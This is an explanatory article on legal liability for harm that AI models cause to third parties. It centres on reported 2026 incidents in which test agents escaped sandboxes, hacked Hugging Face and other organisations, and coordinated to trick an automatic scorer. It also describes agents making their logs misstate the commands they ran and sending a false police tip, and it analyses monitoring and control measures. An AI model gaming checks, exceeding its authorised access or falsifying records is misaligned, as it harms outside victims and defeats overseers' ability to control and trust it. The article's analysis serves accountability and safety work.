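# Who answers when an AI model harms outsiders: usage terms, developers' internal tests and legal liability

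## The parties and the rules that bind each of them

Liability for AI harm concerns who must pay when an AI model injures someone or damages a business. The companies that build the largest models, including OpenAI, sell access under contracts that set out what buyers may do with a model and how the two sides share losses. They also test their models in-house under their own rules. People harmed by a model may have had no part in either arrangement. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was in that position in July 2026, when models under internal test broke into its systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the episode. A victim in that position has to rely on the general law that applies between strangers.

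That law is old, and courts have had few chances to apply it to AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement drafted by six barristers and published in July 2026, describes how existing law would treat harm that nobody intended. The American Law Institute began a similar project, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2024 to draw principles for AI from existing case law, and was still holding meetings on a draft in June 2026. Much of what lawyers now write about AI and liability is therefore prediction based on older cases about cars, cargo and asbestos.

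### Who has a contract with whom

Suppose a travel agency pays a developer for access to a model so that it can offer an assistant that books trips. The *developer* is the company that trains the model and decides how to test and release it. The agency is a *customer*, a business that builds on or deploys a developer's model under a commercial agreement. Anna, who types her holiday plans into the agency's app, is a *user*. Her agreement is with the agency, and she may not know whose model the app uses. If she used ChatGPT directly, she would have a contract with the developer, because OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) form an agreement with each individual user, while separate terms cover businesses. These contracts and the policies attached to them are the model's *usage terms*.

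While trying to book Anna a room, the assistant sends so many requests to a small hotel's website that the site goes down for the weekend. The hotel does no business with the agency and has never heard of the developer. It is a *third party*, meaning a person or organisation harmed by a use of a model without having agreed to the developer's terms for that use.

The hotel hires a security firm to find out what hit its site. The firm is an *external defender*, a security team outside the developer that protects its own or a client's systems, and its contract is with the hotel. A laboratory also examined the model before it went on sale, with the developer's permission and under an access agreement, which makes it an *authorised evaluator*. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, had a similar role after the July breach, when they investigated the models' behaviour and published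 a report separate from OpenAI's.

The parties have four agreements: one between the developer and the agency, one between the agency and Anna, one between the hotel and the security firm, and one between the developer and the laboratory. None of them binds the hotel to the developer or the agency.

### What a contract can do to an outsider

Contract will probably settle most disputes about AI, though not the hotel's. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the English statement, to which he contributed as a member of its expert group, and reports that contract will generally be the main way of allocating losses along the chain of companies that supply and use AI. The drafters thought that cases needing a different analysis might be rare in practice, according to *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, the law firm HSF Kramer's summary of the version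 released for comment early in 2026.

The parties can divide losses among themselves more or less as they like, usually through an *indemnity*, a promise by one party to cover another's losses from outside claims. In the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses, the customer agreed to cover claims about its own application, and OpenAI agreed to cover claims that its service infringed someone's intellectual property. Suppose the hotel sues the developer and wins $40,000. The developer pays the hotel, then bills the agency under the indemnity. If the agency has gone bankrupt, the developer bears the loss. The hotel keeps its money either way, because the indemnity only divides the loss between the developer and the agency.

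The agency and the developer could not have removed the hotel's claim by a contract between themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court's *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002) arose when a restaurant chain dismissed a grill operator, Eric Baker, after he had a seizure at work. Baker had agreed when he applied for the job to settle any dispute by private arbitration. A federal agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, sued the chain in court, and the chain tried to hold the Commission to Baker's promise. Six of the nine justices rejected that attempt. "It goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty," Justice Stevens wrote for them. The three dissenters thought the Commission was bound by Baker's promise because it was really pressing his claim, but they did not argue that contracts bind outsiders.

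The hotel's situation is closer to a cargo case, *Kitz Corp. v. Transcon Shipping Specialists, Inc.*, in which a trucking firm argued before New York's Appellate Division that a contract of carriage limited its liability to $50. The judges rejected the argument because the company claiming against the trucking firm was not a party to that contract and nobody had authority to accept the limit on its behalf. By the same reasoning, a clause that caps what a developer owes its customer does not reduce the hotel's claim.

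The rule has exceptions. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 in essence*, a summary for students of contract law, gives as one example the wrong of inducing a breach of contract, for which an outsider who persuades someone to break a contract may have to pay. A hotel that has done nothing of the kind is not at risk from this exception, but a victim who is also a customer may be bound by the developer's terms. If the hotel pays for the same developer's model to answer guests' emails, it has accepted the terms for that use, quite possibly including a broad arbitration clause. Whether the clause covers damage done by somebody else's assistant would depend on its wording, since the U.S. Supreme Court looks to the language of the contract to decide which disputes the parties agreed to arbitrate. This is why the definition of a third party above depends on the use at issue, not simply on whether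 a company is the developer's customer. A company's role can also change. After the July breach OpenAI invited Hugging Face into its private model-evaluation programme, TechCentral.ie reported, so the victim of one test could become an authorised evaluator in another.

Legislatures can go further than the judges' rule. Article 15 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new law on defective products, bars any contract from limiting a maker's liability to the injured person under the directive, apparently even if that person signed the contract. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a 2026 Colorado statute that divides the blame between developers and the businesses that deploy their systems, according to each one's relative fault, in certain discrimination suits over automated decisions.

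### Safeguards, and why developers switch some of them off

A model on public sale comes with *production safeguards*: it refuses some requests, separate programs called classifiers screen for dangerous activity, and the developer monitors use. Much of this starts with red teaming. Peter Henderson explained in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) that testers write queries meant to provoke harmful behaviour, and developers use the results to build safeguards. Determined users still get round the safeguards with methods known as jailbreaks.

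Safeguards, however, interfere with measuring what a model can do. When a model refuses to attack a piece of software, the tester does not learn whether the attack would have worked. The developer needs to know this because a jailbreak may one day expose any ability the refusal hid. In an *internal evaluation*, a developer's own test of a model, it may therefore remove some of the safeguards on purpose. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident gives this reason for running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, without the production classifiers that would normally stop a model from pursuing high-risk cyber activity. The models also ran without the deployed product's system prompts (standing instructions from the developer) and without its automatic review of actions. The sandbox, an isolated computing environment with controls on what a model could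 reach, was supposed to protect outsiders.

Usage terms do not apply to a developer's internal tests, because a company does not license its model to itself. A customer who bypassed OpenAI's safety measures would have broken the 2025 services agreement, but OpenAI's own researchers do not break it when they turn the same measures off.

Two sets of rules apply to an in-house test. The first is the developer's own policies on who may run a test, on what equipment and with what oversight, which the developer can change at any time. An outsider normally cannot sue to enforce these policies, but a lawyer might cite them in court as evidence of what a careful company does. Industry practice may serve as similar evidence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that emerging standards on red teaming, risk analysis and outside auditing are creating a baseline for other companies to follow. The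 second set is public law, used loosely here to mean law that applies to everyone, whether or not they have signed anything. It includes criminal statutes against breaking into computers, any safety regulation that covers the test, and tort law.

### The legal vocabulary

A tort is a wrongful act or omission that causes harm for which a court can give a remedy. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, describes American tort law as mostly state law, much of which judges have developed case by case. The details vary from place to place, but the main terms are much the same.

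*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The primer's example is a driver who looks at a phone instead of the road and causes a fatal crash.

- A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming certain other people. Drivers owe one to pedestrians and to each other.
- A *breach* is conduct that falls short of the duty, such as looking at the phone.
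- *Causation* has two parts. The harm would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them is direct enough for the law to recognise, which usually means that the driver could reasonably have anticipated that kind of harm.
- An *intervening act* is something that happens after the careless conduct and breaks the chain between it and the harm. If a car owner leaves the keys in the ignition and a thief drives off and hits a cyclist, the owner will argue that the thief's choice was the real cause.

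*Strict liability* is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. In many American states, a dog's owner is liable for a bite even if the owner was holding the lead firmly. *Product liability* is the liability of a maker or seller for harm from a defective product, and in the United States it is often strict. If new brakes fail because of a factory fault, the injured person need not prove that anyone there was careless. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) defines product liability to cover injury to a buyer or a third party, so the injured person need not have bought the car.

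Whether a model is a "product" depends on the country. The European directive counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Whittaker reports that pure software is unlikely to qualify in England under the current 1987 statute, and that the Law Commission intends to review the point.

A company that loses business because of somebody else's AI model can have a weak case even if no contract in the chain binds it, so the hotel may recover nothing. It lost a weekend's bookings and nobody was hurt, and according to the primer, American courts are generally less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss. English law requires a special relationship between the two sides before it will compensate such a loss, according to HSF Kramer's account of the draft. The European directive compensates only natural persons,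 which rules out a hotel company, and it doesn't cover property used exclusively for professional purposes.

### Three situations

The hotel's website could have gone down in three ways, and the law treats them differently enough that arguments about one often fail when applied to another.

**A user misuses a released model.** Anna has a grudge against the hotel, tricks the assistant into ignoring its safeguards and has it flood the site. She is a human wrongdoer and has also broken the usage terms. The developer will argue that her jailbreak was an intervening act, a defence that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* sets out. The drafters of the English statement largely agreed. According to HSF Kramer, they thought a company further up the supply chain was very unlikely to be liable for a stranger's deliberate misuse, and that merely knowing a general-purpose system could be misused was not enough.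 They left open a narrow possibility of liability for a company that creates a model without suitable safeguards while knowing what harm it could do. The final version kept the draft's overall approach and much of its detail, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

**A released model errs in ordinary use.** Anna asks politely for a room, and the assistant unintentionally floods the site with requests because it handles a failed booking badly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that manufacturers ordinarily answer for defects in such accidents, and users for careless use. The manufacturer is harder to identify with a general-purpose model. According to Whittaker's summary, a careless user may be liable, and so may the developer of a narrowly targeted application, which here is the agency. The company that trained the underlying model is, in most circumstances, unlikely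 to be liable for unforeseeable uses of it.

**An unreleased model causes harm during a test.** The developer is testing a new model with some safeguards off, and the model gets out of its sandbox and into the hotel's systems. Neither Anna nor the agency is involved yet, so the developer has no customer to pass the cost to and no user whose misconduct could break the chain of causation. The developer also chose the task and built the sandbox. Older analyses are of limited help here. Henderson's 2023 article, which stressed how hard it would be to hold developers liable, explicitly assumed that models "do not take autonomous actions in the world". The English statement does cover autonomous behaviour. On Whittaker's reading, developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously unless that harm was unforeseeable, so a negligence claim over a test would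 probably depend on what the developer should have foreseen.

Strict product liability applies less readily to a test. US law generally requires proof that the defendant sold the product, and the developer has not sold the model it is testing. Under the European directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. But "putting into service" means a first use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, and the definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. A developer that tests a model on servers in Dublin might therefore find this defence harder to establish than one that runs the same test in California.

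## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the incidents disclosed after it

If a negligence claim over a test depends on what the developer should have foreseen, the most useful record of the July breach is one that shows what people at OpenAI knew and decided. Much of that record comes from OpenAI itself, which published a technical report on 26 August with a timeline that starts in May, two months before the intrusion.

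### Warnings in May, June and early July

OpenAI was running its models as agents, which carried out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet from an environment meant to keep them offline, and an internal team saw instances of this around the same time. Also in May, agents on an unrelated task used strangers' Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July breach. The account use could still matter in court if anyone at OpenAI noticed it at the time, because Hugging Face would then look less like a random victim.

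On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, the hacking test described above, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. They may have reasoned that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. But the agents had taken administrator-level control of a piece of shared internal software the day before, and they kept it for more than a week.

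Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of that software made it fail. Responders returned after another alert on 5 July, and this time they found the compromise. They took the software offline the same day, withdrew the agents' access to it and spent 5 and 6 July closing the gaps. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand that agents had been coordinating. But the responders on 27 June had seen signs of the coordination, as had the internal team in May. A claimant would probably argue that failing to pass this information to the leaders was itself careless.

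### Who noticed the intrusion

On 8 July agents got out of the test environment and onto the open internet. From 11 to 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the live machines that run its service. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated with one another and that 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

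Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous AI agent system had run from start to finish. The company had removed the intruder and reported the incident to law enforcement, but it did not know which model the system used. Commercial models refused to help its responders, who used an open-weight model to analyze more than 17,000 logged events.

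On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later OpenAI received another alert, this time about its own infrastructure, where agents had gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nobody connected the alert with Hugging Face that day. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face material among files that the agents had saved elsewhere, and the two companies compared details and found that they matched. OpenAI stopped the test and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

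In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had detected the attack against it, ended it and published an account of it before OpenAI realised that its models were involved. Nothing in the published chronology suggests that OpenAI would have stepped in before 19 July if Hugging Face had been slower.

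### The damage

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the production machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and gained full control of at least one production machine. They obtained some of the company's production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's report also describes an agent that copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, and another that read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models.

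Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models, public datasets or Spaces, which are applications that users host on the site. It also checked the software it distributes and found it clean. Many other organisations download models and code from Hugging Face, so tampering could have spread the harm to them. On 16 July the company was still investigating whether the breach had affected partners' or customers' data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or its products.

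In an update on 28 July, OpenAI listed four accounts on four other services that the agents had entered during the attack. The agents actively used two of the accounts and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI said it had seen no wider effect on those services. According to the technical report, an agent also ran code inside a space belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, although Modal confirmed that its own platform was intact. These account holders, like Hugging Face, are third parties, though they may have lost very little.

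Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its keys and bring in forensic specialists, and its staff worked around the clock. Its disclosure does not state the cost. Nobody was hurt and no equipment broke, so most of the loss is probably labour and fees. A court might well treat that as purely financial loss, which courts are reluctant to compensate in negligence cases.

### OpenAI's account and its critics

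OpenAI says the attack was an unintended by-product of models trying to solve a test. An internal research prototype carried out most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on public sale, did the rest. Both ran without production safeguards. OpenAI called the prototype a "pre-release model" in its 21 July statement, but said a week later that it had never meant to release the prototype. The company calls the episode "an outlier scenario" that required several conditions at once, including test questions the models could not solve by legitimate means.

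OpenAI also found in a new test that the instructions and software surrounding a model in ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less prone to compromise infrastructure. The company applied its automatic review system to records of the Hugging Face attack and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

These results give some reassurance about the models that OpenAI sells, but they make it harder for OpenAI to defend the test in a dispute. OpenAI had an automatic reviewer that only alerts a person, and it ran the test without it. Unlike a refusal, such an alert need not interfere with the measurement.

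Axios wrote that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", and OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Forlini judged the monitoring inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the test. Axios also highlighted the finding that models had sometimes earned rewards in training after using methods that nobody intended. In one case, an agent exploited a flaw to access a program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received credit for finishing the task. OpenAI accepts that such rewards can reinforce the behaviour. If they did so here, the company's training helped produce the conduct, which makes it harder to argue that the conduct was unforeseeable.

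The criticism seems stronger for the days after 5 July than for 27 June. In June the staff had an ambiguous alert, but by 5 July they knew that agents under test had taken control of internal software, and the tests were running again two days later. In OpenAI's favour, its staff had closed the gaps they knew about, the agents that got out on 8 July used another route, and few people had seen anything like this before. Still, foreseeability usually concerns the kind of harm, so the exact route and victim would matter less.

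Nearly all the evidence on these decisions comes from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. OpenAI promised a technical report and delivered it about a month later.

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 agent transcripts and arranged conversations with staff. It asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). That period starts on the day the tests resumed, so the review did not cover the alert of 27 June or the discovery of 5 July, the events a negligence claim would rely on most.

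OpenAI had first said that the models went to Hugging Face for the answers to the test. That week, investigators from METR and Redwood corrected this account. They told Forlini that the agents could already produce answers by cheating, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer. Forlini also noted that OpenAI's report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. A court would want to see those instructions because they would show what limits, if any, the researchers had set.

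Courts and prosecutors, unlike journalists, can compel a company to hand over documents. In the week of the technical report, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. Other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its internal records.

### Break-ins during tests of other companies' models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three outside organisations. The earliest cases dated from April.

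The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7, which took access credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that had nothing to do with the exercise, and the model used what it obtained there to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the third case, an internal research model broke into a company's web application and stopped after writing in its reasoning that the target was real.

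Anthropic halted its cyber tests on 23 July and notified the three organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them by the time it published, and unlike Hugging Face, neither had noticed anything. A company cannot complain or sue over a break-in it does not know about, so these victims' chance of a remedy began when Anthropic decided to search its logs and tell them.

Anthropic stressed that its models, unlike OpenAI's, had not broken out of their test environment. Irregular, an outside testing company, ran the environment, and a configuration error had left it open to the internet even though the instructions told the models they had no access. Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than a model failure. That is partly fair, but Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning in all four of its runs that the target was real, and it never stopped for that reason. For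 the victim, the explanation mainly affects whom to sue, because both Anthropic and Irregular are possible defendants. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a promise about repairs and probably not an admission of liability.

Irregular was also running the test in which a Meta model got into another company's systems. Meta confirmed on 5 August that the model had exploited a security flaw in a third party's service, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Reuters also cited a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had altered the victim's internal systems. Irregular said the cause was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed, and that there had been no "sandbox escape".

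The UK's AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests models, had a similar problem. On 4 August it revealed that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of its tests. A letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, describes the worst case, in which an agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. Because the institute was running the test, a victim might first ask whether it took enough care, and only then whether the developer did.

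### Slighter effects, and conduct flagged as a problem

The disclosures of September and October mostly concern smaller effects on outsiders, and many concern none at all.

From mid-May, OpenAI agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. Outside researchers documented the activity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had stayed silent for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* gives the company's reason for not disclosing the case, which was that it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". The people who run the wiki would want to know about edits to their own site even if many other sites had been affected in the same way, though similarity to earlier cases may be a sensible test of what the research community needs to hear.

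News emerged later in September that an agent had bypassed the controls on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent opened non-public files, but there was no sign that they included patient records, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). This was unauthorised access to a real government system, but no one is known to have been injured.

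The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October were less serious still. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, it filled in a form saying it might have information about one of them. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. Another model submitted visa applications through the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had processed none of them when Anthropic's reviewers found the activity.

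The delay in reporting angered officials more than the damage did. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that US authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, thought that Anthropic had found the incidents only recently, while reviewing its logs. If so, the company was slow to detect the problem but not necessarily slow to report it. The White House responded by ordering frontier AI companies to disclose known incidents immediately and help the organisations affected.

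Other reports describe behaviour that worried a developer but had no known outside victim. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI flags new incidents of ‘concerning’ behavior*, covers six incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September, all from training or evaluation. An unreleased model wrote notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol instructed itself to invent missing data. An agent that needed an online source to cite put a file on the public internet without asking the user. This last incident comes closer to harm, though Chan mentions no loss to anyone.

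*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 26 September, gives the largest number in circulation. It reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure comes from unnamed sources. It combines internal tests with real-world use and successful attempts with failed ones, and it includes exercises in which testers were trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the cases were not known to have caused real-world harm.

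Such a total can be large because developers run so many tests. If a company carries out 500,000 runs and reviewers object to something in two per cent of them, that makes 10,000 incidents, possibly with no outsider noticing any of them. Anthropic reported a rate of the same order for Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs set up so that it could not finish the task otherwise. METR had listed 44 documented cases across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That list also includes agents that faked results or acted against their own users' wishes, so it is not a count of injured third parties either.

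According to Mills's report, OpenAI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and tried to hack other sites, including some US government sites. The users had accepted OpenAI's terms, but appearing in someone else's picture does not mean a person has accepted them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still described the Hugging Face breach as the most severe incident the company had seen.

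## Who controls a model test, and what outside evaluators may do

When the ExploitGym run set off an alert on 27 June, only OpenAI could have stopped it. Hugging Face did not know the test existed, and OpenAI's customers had no say in it either. A developer that runs an internal evaluation makes at least five decisions that matter to outsiders:

- which safeguards to switch off
- which tasks to set, and what the model can reach while it works on them
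- who or what watches the run
- who may stop it
- who tells outsiders if the test has affected them

### What OpenAI has changed since the breach

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November 2026, explains how the company now handles its most capable ("frontier") models. It divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the model stays in isolated environments for training and testing. During internal deployment, staff use it for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. External deployment is release to customers and the public. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards, according to an account in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

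The decision to switch safeguards off seems to have changed least. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, and adds the production classifiers when staff start using a model for real work. It says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone (training a model to behave as its developer intends) to prevent harm. A model in a research test may therefore run without some of the safeguards that customers get, and outsiders depend on the other four decisions for protection.

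The statement also explains why research can be riskier than a public product. The models have not finished their safety training, and researchers sometimes use them on a scale no ordinary customer would. For example, OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem.

OpenAI has made much bigger changes to what a model can reach. Before the breach, the rules varied between research jobs, and some jobs had web access. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and OpenAI has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out to find gaps.

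On 20 September an agent in training still found a gap and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

That delay seems inconsistent with a rule OpenAI had published in August, under which staff are expected to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. If the rule already applied to this job, staff should have paused it about two hours earlier. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that now halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and also if the system itself fails. This would have saved little time in September, when people took hours to decide.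 The more useful change is probably that monitoring now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

OpenAI has also greatly broadened its monitoring, which now covers all frontier models in research. The monitors read the models' written reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI believes that the system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That would add about $10 million to a training run that would otherwise use $50 million of computing, and a competitor could save that money by monitoring less. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring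 and found several new vulnerabilities.

The company still decides whether to tell outsiders. In August OpenAI promised to make clear who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate". Under its disclosure policy, any employee can propose making an incident public, even if a manager would prefer to keep it quiet. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of safety leaders, settles disagreements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices. But nobody in the process represents the victim, and publishing an incident does not directly notify the company whose server a model has entered.

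OpenAI has also started to document why it believes a training run is safe. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. A full safety case, like those aviation and nuclear companies prepare, would set out the evidence and argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", so it has not promised one for every run. Such documents could matter in court, since a claimant would want to know which risks the developer had considered before it started.

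Besides adding controls, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest planned release for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest category of hacking ability.

### What other developers have promised

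Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause in August, though it had already halted its cyber tests in July while it searched its logs. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and METR reviewed the part of the August 2026 report that deals with misbehaviour in high-stakes settings.

Google DeepMind and Meta made relevant promises before the breach. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews from public launches to large internal deployments of models that reach certain danger thresholds. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached the framework's critical threshold and to limit access to a small number of experts. These commitments apply only when a model reaches a threshold, is deployed, or both. A routine test of a model below the threshold could fall outside them and still damage somebody's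 server.

Like a developer's other internal policies, these are promises that the company can rewrite and that an outsider normally cannot enforce.

### How an outside evaluator gets in

An outside group that wants to test an unreleased model generally needs the developer's permission, and the developer can attach conditions. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) shows how extensive those conditions can be. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, OpenAI trained copies of it to be more dangerous to learn what a malicious user might achieve. METR reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations.

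METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve the published post. OpenAI also gave METR guidelines on which recommendations were in scope. METR disclosed both facts to its readers, but it could not have published a harsher version without OpenAI's approval.

The review of the July breach had somewhat looser terms. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned on two days, then invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. They could freely describe the general terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public.

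OpenAI used that power mainly on the agents' written reasoning. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of it. OpenAI limited the published version to 30 for intellectual property reasons, and the investigators paraphrased others. They stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

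The full report gives the review period as 26 June to 13 July, while Greenblatt's summary gives 7 to 13 July. Virtually all the transcripts the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Greenblatt lists what it left out, including whether the safeguards worked, how far the compromise went and how well OpenAI investigated it. The decisions by OpenAI's staff were therefore outside the agreement whichever dates applied.

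### What the reviewers found

The published report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The longer report shows how a fault in the test escalated into an attack on an outside party.

Some of ExploitGym's tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness the agent was supposed to use could not get anyone into the software. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. One of them set up a message board on 8 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files followed in less than a week.

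Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They believed that the automatic scorer would also read their records and fail any agent that had cheated. Much of what they did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around this check, which, as the reviewers understood it, OpenAI had not put in place.

Two findings bear on who should answer for the harm. Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, though at least one called it malicious and stayed away. Since a model can apparently recognise that an action is outside its task and take it anyway, developers need some protection for outsiders besides their models' judgment. The attack also began with choices OpenAI's staff had made about tasks and shared software, even though nobody there chose Hugging Face as a target.

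In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents also made it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. The reviewers found no successful changes to the original transcripts, and all the examples they saw were small and easy to spot. They also thought the deception rarely seemed aimed at people rather than at the scorer. But a victim usually has to prove what happened from the developer's logs, and if future models become better at falsifying them, a developer might hand over false records in good faith.

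### How independent the review was

Readers of Greenblatt's post on the forum LessWrong argued over whether to call the review independent. One commenter said that no other industry would use the word for a report that the company under investigation could edit, and that METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's goodwill to take part in the next investigation. The commenter praised the reviewers but objected to the terms they worked under. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the reviewers return when the first set of data proved inadequate.

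The reviewers acknowledged that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outside evaluators again. They said this concern had affected some of their judgment calls during editing, but they stood by their conclusions.

They also could not run the internal model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the breach. The three of them had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents mostly ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity under investigation. In one case the analysis did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent description, and a second AI reviewer then suggested that the first had been too harsh.

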